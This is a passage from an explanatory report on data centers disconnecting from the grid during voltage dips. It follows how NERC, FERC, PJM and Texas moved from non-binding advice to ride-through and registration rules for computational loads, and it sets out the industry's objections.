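| West Texas, 7 December 2022 | Substation faults, one cleared late after a breaker failed | About 1,560 (ERCOT) or nearly 1,700 (Reuters) | 60.235 | Not reported; frequency recovered in 12 min 27 s |
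| Virginia, 10 July 2024 | Failed lightning arrester, six dips | About 1,500 | 60.047 | More than 3 hours |
| Virginia, 17 February 2025 | Line fault and lockout, cause not reported | About 1,500 | Not reported | Probably more than 3 hours |
| Ireland, 8 May 2025 | Cable fault | 387 | 50.341 (normal is 50) | Not reported |
| Virginia, 22 July 2026 | Conductor pulled free, repeated reclosing | About 3,800 | 60.092 | Within 30 minutes |

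## NERC's recommendations and the rules that followed

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the January 2025 review of the event, ended with advice for the companies that plan and operate the transmission grid. NERC recommended that they:

- require dynamic models from large customers, meaning computer models of how a load behaves during and just after a disturbance;
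- study how much load a fault could remove and how the grid would respond;
- allow for that loss when they configure automatic reclosing;
- monitor the grid for load losses that coincide with faults;
- set ramp rates in their agreements with large customers, to limit how fast load connects or reconnects.

NERC also listed four unanswered questions: how to define a large load, whether large loads should register with NERC, whether it should change its reliability standards to cover how they connect, and which studies operators should perform.

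The review's recommendations were not binding. NERC can penalize a company only for breaking a reliability standard that FERC has approved, and only if the company belongs to a category on NERC's register. The register had no category for data centers, and utilities were also free to ignore the advice. When a Dominion line failed in July 2026, 18 months after the review, it reclosed on almost exactly the same schedule as the line that failed in July 2024. Dominion may have considered the advice and kept its schedule anyway, since it chose to require new customers to withstand the reclosing.

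### From advice to a federal order

NERC founded a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the event, according to Reuters. The group later became the Large Loads Working Group and wrote a white paper on gaps in the existing standards. NERC (2026) cites that paper as a reason for registering data centers.

In 2025 NERC issued a Level 2 alert on connecting large loads. NERC alerts have three levels: advisories, recommendations and "essential actions". Companies have to report back on the upper two levels, but an alert is not a reliability standard. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC decided to issue a stronger alert because of the findings from the Level 2 alert, while it worked on binding rules.

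NERC issued the Level 3 alert on 4 May 2026 and gave recipients until 3 August to respond. It was the third such alert in NERC's history, according to the law blog Climate Solutions Law (2026). Several of its seven actions repeat the 2025 advice, including those on modeling, studies and protection settings. Others are new, such as fault-recording devices and a formal commissioning process for data centers. The alert went to utilities and grid operators because data-center companies were still unregistered, although NERC (2026) said the actions would benefit them too.

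FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, required NERC to file standards for computational load by 31 December, along with the registration rules needed to apply them. NERC proposed defining computational load as power demand from information technology equipment, such as servers, storage and networking hardware. NERC had told FERC in March that it intended to file by the same date, but the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

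FERC issued the order six days before the 3,800 MW loss in Virginia, so it was not a response to that event. FERC relied on earlier disturbances in which it said computational loads had caused or contributed to grid instability. It cited the January 2025 review as part of its evidence, although NERC had found no significant operating problems in July 2024.

### The ballot and the registration threshold

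Industry members vote on NERC's standards before its board and FERC consider them. The July 2026 event came just before this vote. On 13 August NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, wrote to the heads of power companies, citing the event and urging them to pass the standards on the first ballot. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a consultancy's account of the process, notes that the schedule assumed a lot, since the industry would have to draft, vote on and file an answer within four months.

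The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The requirements will not bind data centers until FERC approves them.

In April, NERC proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kV, with more than 1 MW of information technology equipment. After receiving comments, it raised the size and voltage thresholds in August to 50 MW and 100 kV. It also split the single registration category into two, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, gives the same thresholds for the version that passed in October. The version filed in November very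 probably kept them, because PJM said that month that its own 50 MW definition conformed with the standards NERC was developing.

A higher threshold could leave out much of the load that disconnected in July 2024, when the average loss was 25 MW per load point. The comparison is rough, because a load point may have lost only part of its load, and NERC now applies the test to a "Site", which may combine several load points. But a data center connected below 100 kV would fall outside the rules regardless of size.

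In an order to PJM on 18 June, FERC (2026) proposed a somewhat different definition of a large load: a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak load of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kV. This definition would include a new steel mill, which NERC's would not, but exclude an existing data center.

### What the first standards cover

NERC is writing the standards in two phases. The first consists of three new standards and changes to two existing ones, which NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists. Judging by their titles, they take up most of the 2025 advice:

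| Standard | Subject | Related advice from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Interconnection, studies and modeling data | Dynamic models, studies of load loss |
| CLO-002 | Operational data and communications | None directly |
| CLO-003 | Protection coordination and disturbance monitoring | Reclosing, monitoring |
| FAC-001 and FAC-002 (revised) | Interconnection requirements and studies | Dynamic models, studies of load loss |

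Phase 1 should help grid operators predict which data centers will disconnect, and CLO-003 comes closest to the coordination that Savalia called for. But Phase 1 sets no minimum for ride-through, so a data center could still disconnect at the third dip after supplying an accurate model showing that it would.

Ride-through requirements will probably come in the second phase. NERC owes FERC a plan for that phase by 1 March 2027 and expects to propose more standards during the year. Its working group has already drafted a proposal on how computational loads should perform during disturbances, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). For now, minimum requirements depend on regional grid operators and individual utilities.

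### PJM's ride-through envelope

FERC's June order also told PJM to show that its tariff, the rules under which it provides service, deals adequately with large loads. Among other things, FERC asked whether PJM needed requirements for ride-through and for how load returns. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that by August, after the loss in July, PJM was considering ride-through standards. PJM filed its proposal on 16 November.

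A ride-through envelope states how long a customer must stay connected at each level of voltage. Deeper dips have shorter limits. In a draft dated 1 September, PJM (2026) proposed these:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time to stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | Indefinitely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
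| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |

PJM labeled the draft as subject to revision. When PJM (2026) announced the November filing, it gave the filing's scope and dates but no voltage values, so the final values may differ from those in the draft.

Under the draft, a data center can stay connected without drawing its full load. When voltage falls below 0.50 per unit, it may cut consumption as far as it needs to, so a UPS can switch to battery. It must then restore at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds after voltage returns to normal. Between 0.50 and 0.90 per unit, the data center must keep drawing power and may reduce it only in proportion to the fall in voltage. Cooling equipment may trip below 0.35 per unit, and PJM would then leave it out of the 90% calculation.

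Each dip on 10 July 2024 falls well inside this envelope. Voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit, where the limit is 250 milliseconds, and the longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds. The data centers could have switched to battery each time, but they would have had to return to grid power quickly. Voltage was normal for about 15 seconds between the second and third dips, so nearly all the load should have returned well before the third. A UPS with Schneider's traditional settings would probably have been too slow for the two-second rule, but the company's updated software would have met it.

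The draft also would not have allowed data centers to disconnect because of the high voltage in July 2024. Voltage peaked at 1.07 per unit, within the range where a data center must stay connected indefinitely. If high voltage caused the second drop in July 2026, the draft would have prohibited that too, unless voltage at the data centers was well above the levels PJM charted at its substations.

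### How the rules treat repeated dips

How a rule treats several dips in a row matters most for a repeat of July 2024, because each dip was short enough by itself. Under PJM's draft, a data center may not disconnect or move to backup solely because it has counted a certain number of dips, if it would otherwise have to ride through them. Where equipment limitations make a disturbance counter necessary, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

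A counter set to PJM's minimum would have kept the load on the grid through all six dips of July 2024, but a seventh would have exceeded its limit. A storm that caused faults on two nearby lines could cause more than six dips.

The draft specifies that time outside the normal frequency range accumulates over several disturbances, but it does not specify whether time at low voltage does. If low-voltage time accumulated, the July 2024 dips would have used up the 250-millisecond allowance during the fifth dip, and a data center could then have disconnected. The transfer at the third dip would still have broken the rule, because the first three dips add up to only 166 milliseconds.

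Two utilities in PJM's region already have their own requirements, which Egan and Choi summarize. They differ a great deal:

| Rule | Requirement for repeated dips | Could a site keep a counter set to three dips in a minute? |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's September draft | No counters, or at least six dips in 90 seconds if equipment requires one | No |
| Dominion | At least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each | No |
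| AEP | At least two consecutive excursions outside 0.92 to 1.05 per unit | Apparently yes |

The six attempts in Dominion's standard match the July 2024 total of three at each end of the line. AEP's minimum is much weaker, and the 80 MW data center that tripped in its territory in March 2025, probably at the third dip, would have met it. PJM's draft would require every utility in its region to be at least as strict as PJM, so AEP would have to raise its standard.

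### Texas and the question of existing sites

The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved ride-through rules that took effect in August 2026. They resemble PJM's draft, with the same two-second recovery and allowance for cooling below 0.35 per unit. But Texas exempts many existing and planned sites, including those operating or approved to energize by 14 November 2025. Sites that had signed an interconnection agreement before that date can also be exempt.

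Texas also gave the industry more time on one of the harder requirements, delaying full enforcement for voltage dips between 0.50 and 0.80 per unit until after 1 January 2028. In that range a site may reduce its load in proportion to the voltage, and the rule appears to allow a deeper cut if the load returns within half a second. That would permit a brief switch to battery power, which PJM's draft would not allow.

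PJM's proposal would cover existing sites. It would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give them a year from that date to comply, or a year from the start of commercial operation if that is later. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. All the data centers that disconnected in 2024 and 2026 were existing sites, so under a Texas-style exemption they would not have to change. The September draft went further, allowing PJM to give a site 90 days to comply if it was contributing to problems such as cascading loss of load.

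In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) says the first Texas data centers built to the new standard are about to come online. He argues that firm, predictable rules can protect the grid without slowing development. Cooper runs ON.energy, a power infrastructure developer that may benefit from such rules. New sites are also weak evidence of how hard it will be to modify old ones.

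### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition opposed ride-through requirements before the July 2024 event. In comments to ERCOT in January 2024, it warned that voltage outside the normal range could shorten the life of computer components or damage them beyond repair. It also cited cost and the danger to cooling systems. Reuters reported that ERCOT withdrew its proposal later that year after the coalition opposed it.

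For deep dips, the warning about damaged components is a weaker objection to PJM's draft, because the draft would still let a UPS shield the servers below 0.50 per unit, provided that the load then returns to the grid. The warning is more relevant to shallower dips, when the data center would have to keep drawing power from the grid. The objection about cooling is also stronger. PJM would expect chillers and pumps to keep running above 0.35 per unit, but many of them have no UPS, and some of the voltages in July 2024 were in that range.

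Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, told Reuters that regulators could impose ride-through requirements, but technology companies might then move to states with looser rules. A national standard from NERC would remove much of the incentive to move, which is one reason the second phase matters even where regional rules exist.

Grid operators have responded mainly by citing the scale of the losses. At a FERC conference on 21 October, PJM (2026) called for enforceable requirements for both new and existing loads. In November it said that its proposed standards would have mitigated the July 2026 event if data centers had followed them. This claim is plausible because the draft would have ruled out both a three-dip counter and a slow return after each dip, but it does not show that the older sites could have complied.

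The coalition told ERCOT in 2026 that some of ERCOT's proposed requirements were still years away. If the same is true of PJM's requirements, one year is too short. The coalition does not appear to have published a response to PJM's deadline, which was less than three weeks old in early December. Notes in PJM's September draft say that PJM itself was exploring extensions to both the one-year and the 90-day limits, but its November announcement mentions none.
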